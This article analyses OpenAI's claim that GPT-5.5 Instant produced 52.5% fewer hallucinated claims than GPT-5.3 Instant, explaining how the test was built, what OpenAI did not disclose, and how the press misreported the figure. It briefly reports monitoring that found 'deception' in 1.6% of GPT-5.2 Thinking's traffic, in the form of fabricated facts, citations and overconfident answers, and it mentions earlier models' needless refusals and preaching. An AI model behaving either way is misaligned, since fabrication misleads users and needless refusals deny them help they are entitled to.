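# GPT-5.5 Instant's 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial questions

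## Hallucinated claims and OpenAI's tests for them up to March 2026

On 5 May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. The company reported that the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*).

ChatGPT runs on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write their replies a fragment at a time. These replies can be fluent but false. A model will sometimes cite a court case that never happened, or give a dose that would harm the person taking it, in the same confident tone as the rest of its reply. Researchers call this hallucination. OpenAI tests its models for it and has changed the tests several times, so readers need some idea of what the company counts to interpret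 the 52.5% reduction.

### Claims, answers and rates

A factual claim is a statement that someone could check and find true or false. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take for a headache, and a model replies: "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The usual adult dose is 200 to 400 mg every four to six hours. You can take up to 3,200 mg a day without seeing a doctor. It can irritate the stomach. I hope you feel better soon!"

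That answer makes four factual claims, not counting the good wishes at the end, which can't be checked. The claim about the daily maximum is false. Over-the-counter packets in the United States give a limit of 1,200 mg a day, and 3,200 mg is the maximum for patients under a doctor's supervision. This is a hallucinated claim, meaning a false statement of fact in a model's answer. It is worded like the other claims, and it is the only sentence in the answer that could hurt somebody.

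OpenAI reports two error rates. The claim-level error rate is the share of all factual claims in a set of answers that a checker judges false. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. If the set held only the ibuprofen answer, in which one in four claims is false, the claim-level rate would be 25% and the response-level rate would be 100%.

Across many answers, the gap between the claim-level and response-level error rates depends on how the false claims are distributed. If 100 answers contain four claims each and 40 of the 400 claims are false, the claim-level error rate is 10%. The response-level error rate is 40% if each false claim is in a different answer, but 10% if all 40 are in ten answers.

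If a newer model answers the same 100 prompts at the same length and makes 19 false claims where the old one made 40, the claim-level error rate drops from 10% to 4.75%. That is an absolute reduction of 5.25 percentage points and a relative reduction (the fall as a share of the old rate) of 52.5%. A fall from 40% to 19%, or from 1% to 0.475%, is also a relative reduction of 52.5%, so readers can't tell from that figure alone how often the newer model is still wrong.

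### Instant and Thinking models

Both models in the May comparison are Instant models, the fast ones that ChatGPT uses for everyday questions. The split between fast and reasoning models dates from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety and reliability tests, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for difficult ones, and a router that picks between them based on the conversation. The card calls the models gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. A later addendum also used the name GPT-5 Instant for ChatGPT's default model, and from GPT-5.1 on the public names were Instant and Thinking.

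Instant and Thinking models differ in how much they reason before answering. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes, to train its Thinking models to write out a long chain of reasoning first, in which they can try a different approach or catch their own mistakes. An Instant model does little of this. The distinction has become somewhat less sharp, since GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when a question called for reasoning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Still, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) confirms that the company deploys GPT-5.5 Instant at a low reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

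When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it also presented the Instant version as the one for information-seeking questions and how-tos, and the Thinking version as the one for long documents, step-by-step mathematics and planning. A person who types a quick question about a drug or a tenancy deposit is therefore likely to get an Instant answer. But most of the low error rates that OpenAI published in 2025 are for Thinking models.

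### GPT-5: both rates, on ordinary conversations

For the GPT-5 system card, published on 7 August 2025, OpenAI had the new models and their predecessors answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. An automated grader, a language model with web access, then checked the claims in the answers for major and minor factual errors. People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. The claim-level error rate included both major and minor errors, while the response-level rate was the share of answers with at least one major error.

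In the text of the card OpenAI gave the results as relative reductions. The fast model, gpt-5-main, had a claim-level error rate 26% below that of GPT-4o, the fast model before it, and 44% fewer answers with a major error. For gpt-5-thinking the reductions against o3, an earlier reasoning model, were 65% and 78%. The absolute rates are in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

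| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (fast, older) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main (fast) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 (reasoning, older) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking (reasoning) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The fast model's 26% improvement was a fall of 3.3 percentage points in the share of claims that were wrong. In August 2025, the fast model, which answered most ChatGPT questions, still got nearly one claim in ten wrong on ordinary prompts with web access. The reasoning model was wrong less than half as often.

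Judging by the last column, gpt-5-main also made fewer claims per answer. If about 90% of its claims were correct and an average answer held 5.9 correct ones, it made roughly 6.5 claims per answer, compared with about 7.8 for GPT-4o by the same calculation. False claims per answer therefore fell from about 1.0 to about 0.6, or some 38%, while the rate of false claims fell 26%. Part of that 38% drop came from answers making fewer claims, which also meant almost one fewer correct claim per answer. A company can therefore report different reductions for the same two models depending on whether it counts false claims or measures their rate.

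By the same arithmetic, gpt-5-thinking made about one false claim for every three answers, yet the chart shows that fewer than one answer in twenty contained a major error. Either most of its mistakes were minor, or they were concentrated in a small number of answers. OpenAI did not publish the split between major and minor errors.

The card's second group of tests uses public question sets. LongFact contains prompts for detailed answers about objects (such as people or places) or broad concepts, and FActScore contains prompts for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used o3 to grade these answers in two steps. First, o3 listed each answer's factual claims that were relevant to the prompt. Then OpenAI split the list into batches of ten and gave each batch to a copy of o3, which searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

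OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows that its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, got at most 1% of claims wrong on all three sets of these questions, against 4.5% to 5.7% for o3. Both models did worse without browsing, especially on the biographies. On those, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows gpt-5-thinking at 3.7% and o3 at 24.2%, which is about four times o3's rate on the same questions with browsing.

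The fast model did far worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI ran without web access. It answered 46% of the questions correctly and 47% incorrectly, and gave no answer to about 7%. Its hallucination rate on ChatGPT traffic was 9.6%, which shows how much the rate depends on the test. SimpleQA used different questions, removed web access and graded each short answer as a whole.

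SimpleQA also shows the value of abstention, which means saying "I don't know" instead of answering. The small GPT-5 model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right, and o4-mini, an older small model, got 24%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Nearly all of that difference came from o4-mini guessing on questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini left unanswered.

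### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2: a missing test, then legal and financial topics

GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November 2025. Its system card addendum has results on disallowed content, attempts to get around the safety rules, and image inputs, but none on hallucinations. OpenAI published nothing about the model's factual accuracy until a month later, when it used GPT-5.1 Thinking as the baseline for its successor.

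OpenAI released that successor, GPT-5.2, on 11 December 2025. In the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), it wrote that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. It made a more modest claim in the system card released the same day, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which described GPT-5.2 Thinking as performing "on par with (or slightly better) than its predecessors".

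With a search tool, 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers had no error, up from 91.2%. The share of answers with errors thus fell by 2.7 points, from 8.8% to 6.1%, a relative reduction of about 30%. Without search, the share of error-free answers rose from 87.3% to 88.0%, a relative reduction in errors of about 6%, which the announcement reports only in an appendix table. Almost all the improvement depended on search. OpenAI also ran the model at the maximum reasoning effort available, under very different conditions from those of a quick Instant answer.

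The size of the reduction also depended on the baseline. AIgazine, a news site, gave the card's figures for answers with a major error as 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If those figures are right, GPT-5.1 made major errors slightly more often than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2's relative reduction was 34% against GPT-5.1 but only 21% against GPT-5.

AIgazine gave claim-level error rates of 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8% for the same three models. These are hard to reconcile with the 4.5% that OpenAI reported in August for GPT-5's reasoning model. The claim-level rate had fallen to a quarter of its old value, while the rate of answers with a major error had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model alone would not explain this, so something in the test must have changed, perhaps the prompts or the grader, though the card's section on hallucinations describes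 no change. Rates from different OpenAI system cards are therefore best not compared.

A blog, techboyis (2025), reported an "average hallucination rate" of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. It was probably quoting response-level rates without web access, since 12.7% is exactly the share of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers that contained an error when it could not search. Readers could therefore find GPT-5.2 Thinking's "hallucination rate" given as 0.8% in one report and 10.9% in another. OpenAI noted in the announcement that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level ones because most answers contain many claims.

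The GPT-5.2 card did add something new that bears directly on the May figure, a breakdown by topic. OpenAI used a language model to sort the ChatGPT prompts and pick out those in five areas:

- business and marketing research
- financial and tax questions
- legal and regulatory questions
- reviewing and developing academic essays
- current events and news

With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five domains, including law and finance. That is a low absolute rate, but it describes a Thinking model with web access. The questions were ones that people happen to ask, not ones OpenAI picked for difficulty, so many were presumably easy. OpenAI drew no conclusion about GPT-5.2 Instant in the text of the card.

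OpenAI tested health answers separately from the five areas, using HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and either consumers or health professionals. Graders score each answer against a list of criteria for that conversation. The score measures overall quality and safety, so an answer can lose marks for not asking about a patient's symptoms even if every claim in it is true. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.1.

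In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI also counts fabricated facts and citations as "deception", along with final answers that are more confident than the model's own reasoning supports. The company ran automated monitors over the reasoning behind a large sample of real conversations and found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's traffic. In one test, OpenAI asked questions about images it had removed, and GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to answer as if the image were there. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict formats, such as an instruction to output only an integer, which leave a model no room to reply that the image is missing.

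### GPT-5.3 Instant: harder prompts and four percentages

On 3 March 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's most-used model with GPT-5.3 Instant. The announcement, *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), is mostly about changes in tone, including fewer needless refusals, less preaching and an end to telling users to stop and take a breath. But in one example, OpenAI asked two models to name the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which belonged to the previous offseason, and confidently gave four reasons why it mattered. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's move to the Los Angeles Dodgers. The claim about Soto was a hallucination in the ordinary sense, though OpenAI presented the example as showing an improvement in freshness and relevance.

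OpenAI measured accuracy with two internal sets of prompts, neither of which resembles average traffic. The high-stakes set covers fields such as medicine, law and finance. The user-flagged set consists of de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users had marked as containing factual errors. OpenAI ran both sets with and without web access. On the high-stakes set, GPT-5.3 Instant's hallucination rate was 26.8% lower with web access and 19.7% lower without it. On the user-flagged set, the reductions were 22.5% and 9.6%.

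All four figures are relative reductions, and OpenAI published no absolute rates with them. The 26.8% reduction could therefore mean a fall in the error rate from 4% to about 2.9%, or from 20% to about 14.6%. OpenAI also did not specify whether it was counting claims or answers. It described the baseline only as "prior models". GPT-5.2 Instant is the most likely baseline, because all the worked examples in the announcement compare GPT-5.3 Instant with it.

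The most informative part of the announcement was its separate results with and without web access, which the single headline figure in May did not provide. On both sets the reduction was larger with the web, and on the user-flagged set it was more than twice as large. This fits OpenAI's description of the new model as relying less on search results and weighing them better against its existing knowledge. A good part of the progress seems to have come from better use of sources, and a smaller part from greater knowledge or less guessing. Users whose questions did not trigger a search would have benefited less.

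The user-flagged set is biased in favor of new models because it collects conversations in which earlier models failed. The earlier models therefore have a high error rate on it, and a new model that was no better in general could still look better by failing in different places. If this bias were strong, the reductions should have been larger on this set than on the high-stakes set. They were smaller in both web settings, which suggests that the bias explains little of the reductions.

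OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), dated a day before the announcement, has no section on hallucinations, so the four percentages rest on two paragraphs of a product page. The card does include HealthBench results, which were slightly worse than the previous model's, though a model can make fewer false statements about medicine and still handle a patient's question slightly less well. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1%, compared with 55.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant, and 25.9% compared with 26.8% on the harder portion. The new model was better at hedging when the uncertainty could not be removed and at asking for important missing information. It was 10.1 percentage points worse at asking about the situation before referring someone elsewhere, and its accuracy fell by 5.5 points in cases where local healthcare conditions might matter without this being obvious.

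OpenAI released GPT-5.4 the same month. It reported in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that, on prompts users had flagged, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

OpenAI never made an Instant version of GPT-5.4, so the baseline for GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, was GPT-5.3 Instant. The 52.5% reduction is relative to that model's error rate on high-stakes prompts.

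## The May 2026 test behind the 52.5% figure

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, it described the hallucination test in two documents. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), gives the percentages with almost no explanation of how the company got them. The system card describes the method without repeating the percentages.

The model began reaching all ChatGPT users that day, on both free and paid plans, and replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default. OpenAI promised paying users another three months of access to the older model, which had been released two months earlier. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, wrote that the company hadn't explained why it skipped from 5.3 to 5.5.

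OpenAI tested both models on high-stakes prompts in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and wrote in the announcement that GPT-5.5 Instant made "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than its predecessor. For difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it reported a 37.3% reduction in "inaccurate claims". The change from "hallucinated" to "inaccurate" probably isn't meaningful, because the system card describes a single grading procedure for all the prompts.

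### Three sets of prompts

The hallucination section of the card is about a page long. In it, OpenAI describes three sets of prompts, two of which match the figures in the announcement:

| Prompt set | How OpenAI chose the prompts | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | Typical of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts | No figure in the text |
| User-flagged | Conversations that users of earlier models had marked as containing factual errors | 37.3% |
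| High-stakes | Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | 52.5% |

OpenAI calls the factuality-heavy set its primary one. It is also the closest of the three to everyday use, though it leaves out the many conversations in which facts hardly matter, such as a request to make an email friendlier. Neither document's text gives a percentage for this set. OpenAI wrote only that the new model improved significantly on every set, "particularly on high stakes domains". The reduction on the primary set was therefore presumably smaller than 52.5%, which is the best-known figure from the launch and the best of the three results.

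The user-flagged set can only contain errors that somebody noticed. A tenant who believes a wrong appeal deadline has no reason to flag the conversation. So the set probably leans toward mistakes that are easy to catch, such as a dead link or a false statement about the user's own profession. OpenAI describes these conversations as historically prone to hallucination, not as a representative sample of ChatGPT traffic.

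OpenAI chose the prompts for the high-stakes set by topic and difficulty. As an invented example, a difficult medical prompt might ask whether someone who takes lithium can use ibuprofen for a bad back. Ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels, so a wrong answer could put the person in hospital. OpenAI published no prompts from any of the sets, and it didn't explain whether the high-stakes prompts came from real conversations or from specialists who wrote them for the test.

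OpenAI also did not explain what made the prompts difficult, which could affect the result. If doctors and lawyers judged the difficulty, the selection would favor neither model. If OpenAI picked prompts that its earlier models had got wrong, the selection may have put GPT-5.3 Instant at a disadvantage, and part of the 52.5% would come from the choice of prompts. There is some reason to suspect this, because OpenAI introduces the hallucination tests as scenarios in which "the model is most likely to hallucinate", and it built the card's tests of disallowed content around cases that its existing models handled badly.

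### Why OpenAI chose hard prompts

OpenAI has a good reason to use hard prompts. It wants a test that can detect a difference between one model and the next, or in its words, "a sensitive research signal over time".

Suppose two models each make 1,000 claims in answer to easy questions, and the older model gets ten wrong and the newer one five. The newer model may really be half as error-prone, but two equally good models could easily differ that much by chance. If the older model got 200 of 1,000 claims wrong on hard questions and the newer one 100, the relative reduction would still be 50%, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Hard prompts produce more errors, so researchers need fewer prompts to detect an improvement.

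The results don't show how often errors occur in real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that the values "do not reflect production prevalence". Error rates in ordinary use are probably lower, since most questions are easier than the ones in this test.

The relative reduction could be larger or smaller than 52.5% in ordinary use. If GPT-5.5 Instant improved mostly on obscure questions, such as rare drug interactions, a user who asks about common painkillers will see little improvement. If it mostly reduced simple mistakes, the reduction on easy questions could be larger. A figure for the factuality-heavy set would have helped show how the reduction varies with the type of question.

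### How the grader turned answers into rates

The models answered the prompts, and an automated grader with web access checked the answers for factual errors. OpenAI used the grader's verdicts to calculate a claim-level and a response-level error rate for each set. The announcement's phrase "fewer hallucinated claims" suggests that the 52.5% figure is the reduction in the claim-level rate.

The company defines that rate as the percentage of claims "across responses" that contain a factual error, which suggests that it pooled all the claims. Long answers then count for more than short ones. If one answer has 3 false claims out of 30 and another has 2 out of 5, the pooled rate is 5 out of 35, or about 14%, while the average of the two answers' rates is 25%. A model with a higher error rate in short answers than in long ones would therefore have a lower pooled rate than average rate.

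In May, the response-level rate counted an answer as wrong if it had any factual error. This is stricter than the rate OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, which counted only answers with a major error. The announcement has no response-level figure, so readers don't know how much GPT-5.5 Instant reduced the share of high-stakes answers with a factual error.

An example in the announcement shows that such counting can be awkward. A user uploads a worked solution to the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks whether it looks okay. The solution contains an algebra mistake, but both models first call it correct. Both then find that the user's answer, x = 3, doesn't satisfy the equation. GPT-5.3 Instant concludes that there is no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant identifies the mistake and solves the corrected equation, which gives (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37.

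The second answer is stronger, as OpenAI says, but it still opens with a false statement, so both answers could count as containing an error under the May rule. The claim-level rate would at least reflect the older model's false conclusion. OpenAI didn't explain how its grader treats a false claim that the model corrects a few lines later.

It is also unclear whether "52.5% fewer" refers to the number of false claims or to their share of all claims. The two would differ if the new model's answers were longer or shorter. OpenAI's announcement doesn't show which is meant, because its figure of 30.2% fewer words for GPT-5.5 Instant describes a single reply about a talkative coworker.

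The model versions also matter a little. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with the latest version of each older model, so the baseline may not be exactly the GPT-5.3 Instant it released in March. GPT-5.5 Instant changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its successors, lists a May update and a June update separately from the original. The 52.5% figure applies to the original, which many users had for only a few weeks.

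### What OpenAI did not disclose

The most important omission is the error rates. OpenAI published them only as bars in a chart image, and extracting text from the card's web page or PDF recovers the chart's caption but not its values. Without the rates, readers can't tell how often the model still gets a high-stakes claim wrong.

The company also didn't disclose how many prompts it used, although elsewhere in the card it gives the size of several tests, including 350 questions on virology and more than 600 prompts on bias. A small test would make the result imprecise. In the earlier example, 40 false claims fell to 19, a reduction of 52.5%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true reductions that would fit the data) runs from about 18% to 72%. If 4,000 false claims had fallen to 1,900, the interval would run from about 50% to 55%.

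Both intervals are accurate only if each claim is right or wrong independently of the others. But a model that misidentifies a drug will probably get its dose and side effects wrong too, so accurate intervals would be wider.

The text of the hallucination section gives no confidence interval or significance test, though OpenAI did test for significance in its disallowed-content evaluations. It used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which one model passed and the other failed to assess whether chance could explain the imbalance. The same test would have suited the response-level rate, since each answer either contains an error or doesn't. "Significant improvements" in the hallucination section may simply mean large ones. Three months later, OpenAI reported results on the same three prompt sets and called one new model's gains "statistically significant", but again gave the rates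 only in a chart.

OpenAI also didn't publish separate results for medicine, law and finance, and the overall reduction of 52.5% could hide large differences between them. For example, if GPT-5.3 Instant made 200 false claims in each field and GPT-5.5 Instant made 40 in medicine, 95 in law and 150 in finance, the total would fall from 600 to 285, a 52.5% reduction. But the reduction would be 80% in medicine and only 25% in finance. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts in each field either, so most of them might come from a single field.

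The card also does not identify the grader or give its error rate. For GPT-5, OpenAI at least reported how often people agreed with its grader.

OpenAI didn't specify the reasoning effort it used for the hallucination test. ChatGPT runs GPT-5.5 Instant at a low setting, but OpenAI used a higher one for the card's cybersecurity tests to find out the most the model could do. A low setting seems more likely for the hallucination test, since its purpose was to compare two everyday models. If OpenAI did use a higher setting, ChatGPT users would be getting a less accurate model than the one it tested.

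### Knowledge, searching or both

Neither document makes clear whether the tested models could search the web. The card mentions web access only for the grader, which used it to check the answers. GPT-5.5 Instant has a search tool in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's help page. OpenAI had reported results with and without web access for GPT-5 and, in March, for GPT-5.3 Instant, but in May it published only one figure each for the high-stakes and user-flagged sets.

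This makes the improvement hard to explain. In the announcement, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at "deciding when to use web search". Many legal and financial facts, such as tax thresholds, contribution limits and court fees, change every year, so a model that answers from memory will often give last year's figure. Looking the figure up will make its answers right more often, even without new training on tax. If the tested models could search, better decisions about when to do so could account for much of the 52.5% reduction.

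The reduction may also come from broader knowledge or greater caution in the new model. A model that replies "I can't confirm the current limit" makes one fewer claim that could be false. OpenAI published no abstention figures for this test, so readers can't tell how much caution contributed.

Running both models on the same prompts with search switched off would show how much of the gain depends on the web. The March results suggest that some of it does, since GPT-5.3 Instant's reductions were larger with web access than without. If the same pattern held in May, customers of a business that uses the model in its own app without a search tool would get less than the full benefit.

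### How the press reported the figure

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported both percentages and specified that one applied to high-stakes prompts and the other to conversations users had flagged. It also warned that people may trust a more accurate model more, even though the model still gets things wrong.

For example, someone who comes across ten false claims a month and checks half of what they read will believe about five of them. If a new model cuts the ten to 4.75 and the person stops checking, they will believe all 4.75, and nearly all the benefit of the better model would be lost.

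Other outlets left out the conditions. According to Peters's headline, GPT-5.5 Instant reduced "ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%". The Verge's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less* (2026) gave no number in its headline and opened more cautiously, writing that the model "might not make stuff up as much". Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reported the 52.5% as a result of "internal testing" without mentioning high-stakes prompts. It also attributed the figure to "GPT-5.5", a name OpenAI uses for the slower Thinking model.

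A blog post from Duke University (2026) named the three fields and described them as "technical domains", but left out that OpenAI had chosen difficult prompts within them.

The 52.5% figure comes from difficult questions in three fields, and OpenAI warned that its test doesn't represent the average user's experience. The company didn't measure whether the average ChatGPT answer now contains half as many false claims, though readers of these reports could easily conclude that it does. SiliconANGLE's report that users should see fewer made-up facts is better supported, because the model improved on all three sets, but the results don't show how many fewer users should expect.

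MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, made a more serious error in its blog post *GPT-5.5 Instant Cuts Hallucination Rates by 50%+*. The post said that hallucination rates in medical, legal and financial use had dropped "from ~20% to ~3%", and attributed the numbers to "cited studies" without naming any. Neither the announcement nor the text of the system card contains these numbers, and they don't match the 52.5% reduction that OpenAI published. A fall from 20% to 3% is a relative reduction of 85%, while a 52.5% reduction from 20% would leave a rate of 9.5%.

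The first post apparently presented an industry trend as the result of one release. Another MindStudio post described the same fall from 20% to 3% as a trend across leading models over the past couple of years, and said GPT-5.5's improvement came on top of it. The first post also got OpenAI's algebra example wrong, giving the solution as "x ≥ 1", which is only a condition that the solution has to meet.

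MindStudio based practical advice on the mistake. It told businesses to measure error rates on their own tasks and keep some human review, but it also said that a review process designed for a 20% error rate is "over-engineered for a 3% rate", and that in financial work they could move from reviewing everything to spot checks. If a firm's error rate was 20%, a 52.5% reduction would lower it to 9.5%, more than three times the rate its staff would expect when spot-checking.

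## What a 52.5% fall means for a whole answer

A person who asks ChatGPT about a drug or a tax bill mostly wants to know whether anything in the answer is wrong. The chance of at least one false claim depends on the 52.5% reduction in the claim-level error rate, but also on how often the older model made false claims and how many claims the answer contains.

### From claims to answers

Suppose an answer contains n claims, each with the same probability p of being false, independently of the others. The probability that all n claims are true is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

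If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one error is about 88%. A 52.5% reduction lowers each claim's chance of being false to 4.75% and the answer's chance of an error to about 62%. The average number of false claims per answer falls from two to about one, but most answers still contain at least one. If each claim starts with a 2% chance of being false, the same reduction lowers it to 0.95%, and the answer's chance of an error falls by nearly half, from about 33% to 17%.

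The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer answers. All the starting rates are illustrative.

| Claim-level error rate | Answer with 5 claims | Answer with 20 claims | Answer with 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% falls to 0.95% | 10% to 5% | 33% to 17% | 55% to 32% |
| 10% falls to 4.75% | 41% to 22% | 88% to 62% | 99% to 86% |
| 20% falls to 9.5% | 67% to 39% | 99% to 86% | 100% to 98% |

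The benefit to a whole answer shrinks toward the bottom right because those answers contain several errors each. Correcting two of an answer's four false claims still leaves it wrong. When errors are rare, most wrong answers contain only one, and correcting it makes the answer right.

A 10% error rate and 20 claims per answer are both plausible. GPT-5's fast model got 9.6% of its claims wrong on ordinary prompts in August 2025, though on a different test and with only six or seven claims per answer. Health answers are longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench averaged 1,922 characters, or about 300 words, so 20 claims would mean one every 15 words.

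Someone who asks the model five questions and gets 20 claims in each answer reads 100 claims. If 2% of claims are false, the chance that at least one of those 100 is false is about 87%. At 0.95%, it is still about 62%.

### When errors cluster

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. If a model applies California's rules to a tenant in Texas, its statements about notice periods, deposits and repairs may all be wrong, while its next answer, to a tenant in California, may contain no errors.

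If 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and 200 of those 2,000 claims are false, about 88 answers will have at least one false claim when errors fall independently. If the errors come in clusters of ten, only 20 answers will have any, but each of those will have ten false claims rather than an average of about two.

It also makes the effect of an improvement harder to predict. Suppose a newer model makes 95 false claims where the old one made 200. If it identifies the right state in half of the 20 bad answers, about ten bad answers remain, and the response-level and claim-level error rates both fall by about half. If it still goes wrong in all 20 answers but makes about five false claims in each instead of ten, the claim-level rate falls by the same 52.5% but the response-level rate doesn't change.

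When false claims are clustered in fewer answers, each bad answer is easier to catch. If ten of an answer's 20 claims are false, a user who checks one at random has a 50% chance of finding an error, compared with 5% if only one is false.

Counting wrong answers directly avoids all these assumptions. OpenAI did this for its headline figure three months later. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts. This kind of figure applies to whole answers, regardless of their length or how the errors are distributed among them.

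### GPT-5.5 Thinking: 23% and 3%

The error rate per claim and the error rate per response can change by very different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published twelve days before the Instant launch, compared the Thinking model with GPT-5.4 on user-flagged conversations. The Thinking model's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", while its responses contained a factual error "3% less often".

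Taken literally, the first phrase means that the share of true claims rose by 23%. That would be impossible if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already true, because the new share would exceed 100%. If 80% had been true, the share would have risen to 98.4% and the error rate would have fallen from 20% to 1.6%. Such a large fall is hard to reconcile with almost as many answers containing an error as before. OpenAI probably meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, which is the wording it had used for GPT-5.4 in March.

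OpenAI explained the gap between 23% and 3% by saying that GPT-5.5 tends to make more factual claims per response. Suppose the older model made 20 claims per answer and got 5% of them wrong, and the newer one made 25 and got 3.85% wrong, a rate 23% lower. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains an error falls from about 64% to about 62.5%, a relative reduction of between 2% and 3%. In this example, the extra claims nearly cancel the improvement in accuracy per claim, and an answer still contains about one false claim on average.

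More claims may not be the whole explanation. If GPT-5.4's answers in these conversations averaged about four false claims each, nearly all of them would still have contained at least one after a 23% cut, even at the same length. OpenAI reported no claim counts, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. The blogger thezvi, reviewing the card in *GPT 5.5*, wasn't sure that the two numbers represented a general improvement.

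The five extra claims, nearly all of them true, may be just what a user needed. But the example shows that a 52.5% reduction in one rate doesn't imply an equal reduction in the other.

### Fewer false claims or a lower rate of them

Taken literally, "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" refers to the number of hallucinated claims. If OpenAI measured that number, a model could achieve part of the reduction by saying less.

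Suppose GPT-5.3 Instant made 2,000 claims, 200 of them false, and GPT-5.5 Instant answered the same prompts with 30% fewer claims and 52.5% fewer false ones. GPT-5.5 Instant would have made 1,400 claims, 95 of them false. The error rate would have fallen from 10% to 6.8%, a relative reduction of only about 32%. The rest of the drop in false claims would come from shorter answers, which would also contain fewer true claims, 1,305 instead of 1,800.

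The number of false claims could also fall by more than the rate. If the rate fell by 52.5% and the answers contained 30% fewer claims, there would be about 67% fewer false claims.

The 52.5% is most likely the fall in the claim-level error rate, which OpenAI described more loosely in the announcement. The system card, released the same day, covers the same comparison and describes only claim-level and response-level error rates, not a count of false claims. If the 52.5% is a fall in the claim-level rate, shorter answers alone could not have produced it, because dropping true and false claims in equal proportion leaves the rate unchanged.

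A model could still lower its rate of hallucinated claims by leaving out the claims it is most likely to get wrong. A lawyer who stops quoting exact filing fees from memory will make fewer errors per statement, but clients will have to look up the fees themselves.

### Did the answers get shorter?

The 30% in that example is based on reports from several outlets that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were about 30% shorter than its predecessor's. Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* limited the claim to "certain scenarios", but eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reported cuts of 30.2% in words and 29.2% in lines as a general feature of the new model.

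Both numbers describe a single reply, about a talkative coworker, in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also called the new model's responses in general "tighter and more to-the-point", but gave no percentage for this.

Answers to medical questions got longer. The system card gives average lengths for four versions of HealthBench, a set of health conversations that graders score against lists of criteria. HealthBench Hard contains the more difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria on which doctors agreed, and HealthBench Professional covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot.

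| Health test | Characters per answer, GPT-5.3 Instant | Characters per answer, GPT-5.5 Instant | Increase | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,724 | 1,922 | 11% | 49.6 to 51.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,693 | 1,794 | 6% | 20.2 to 22.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 1,717 | 1,919 | 12% | 94.6 to 94.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 2,285 | 2,775 | 21% | 32.9 to 38.4 |

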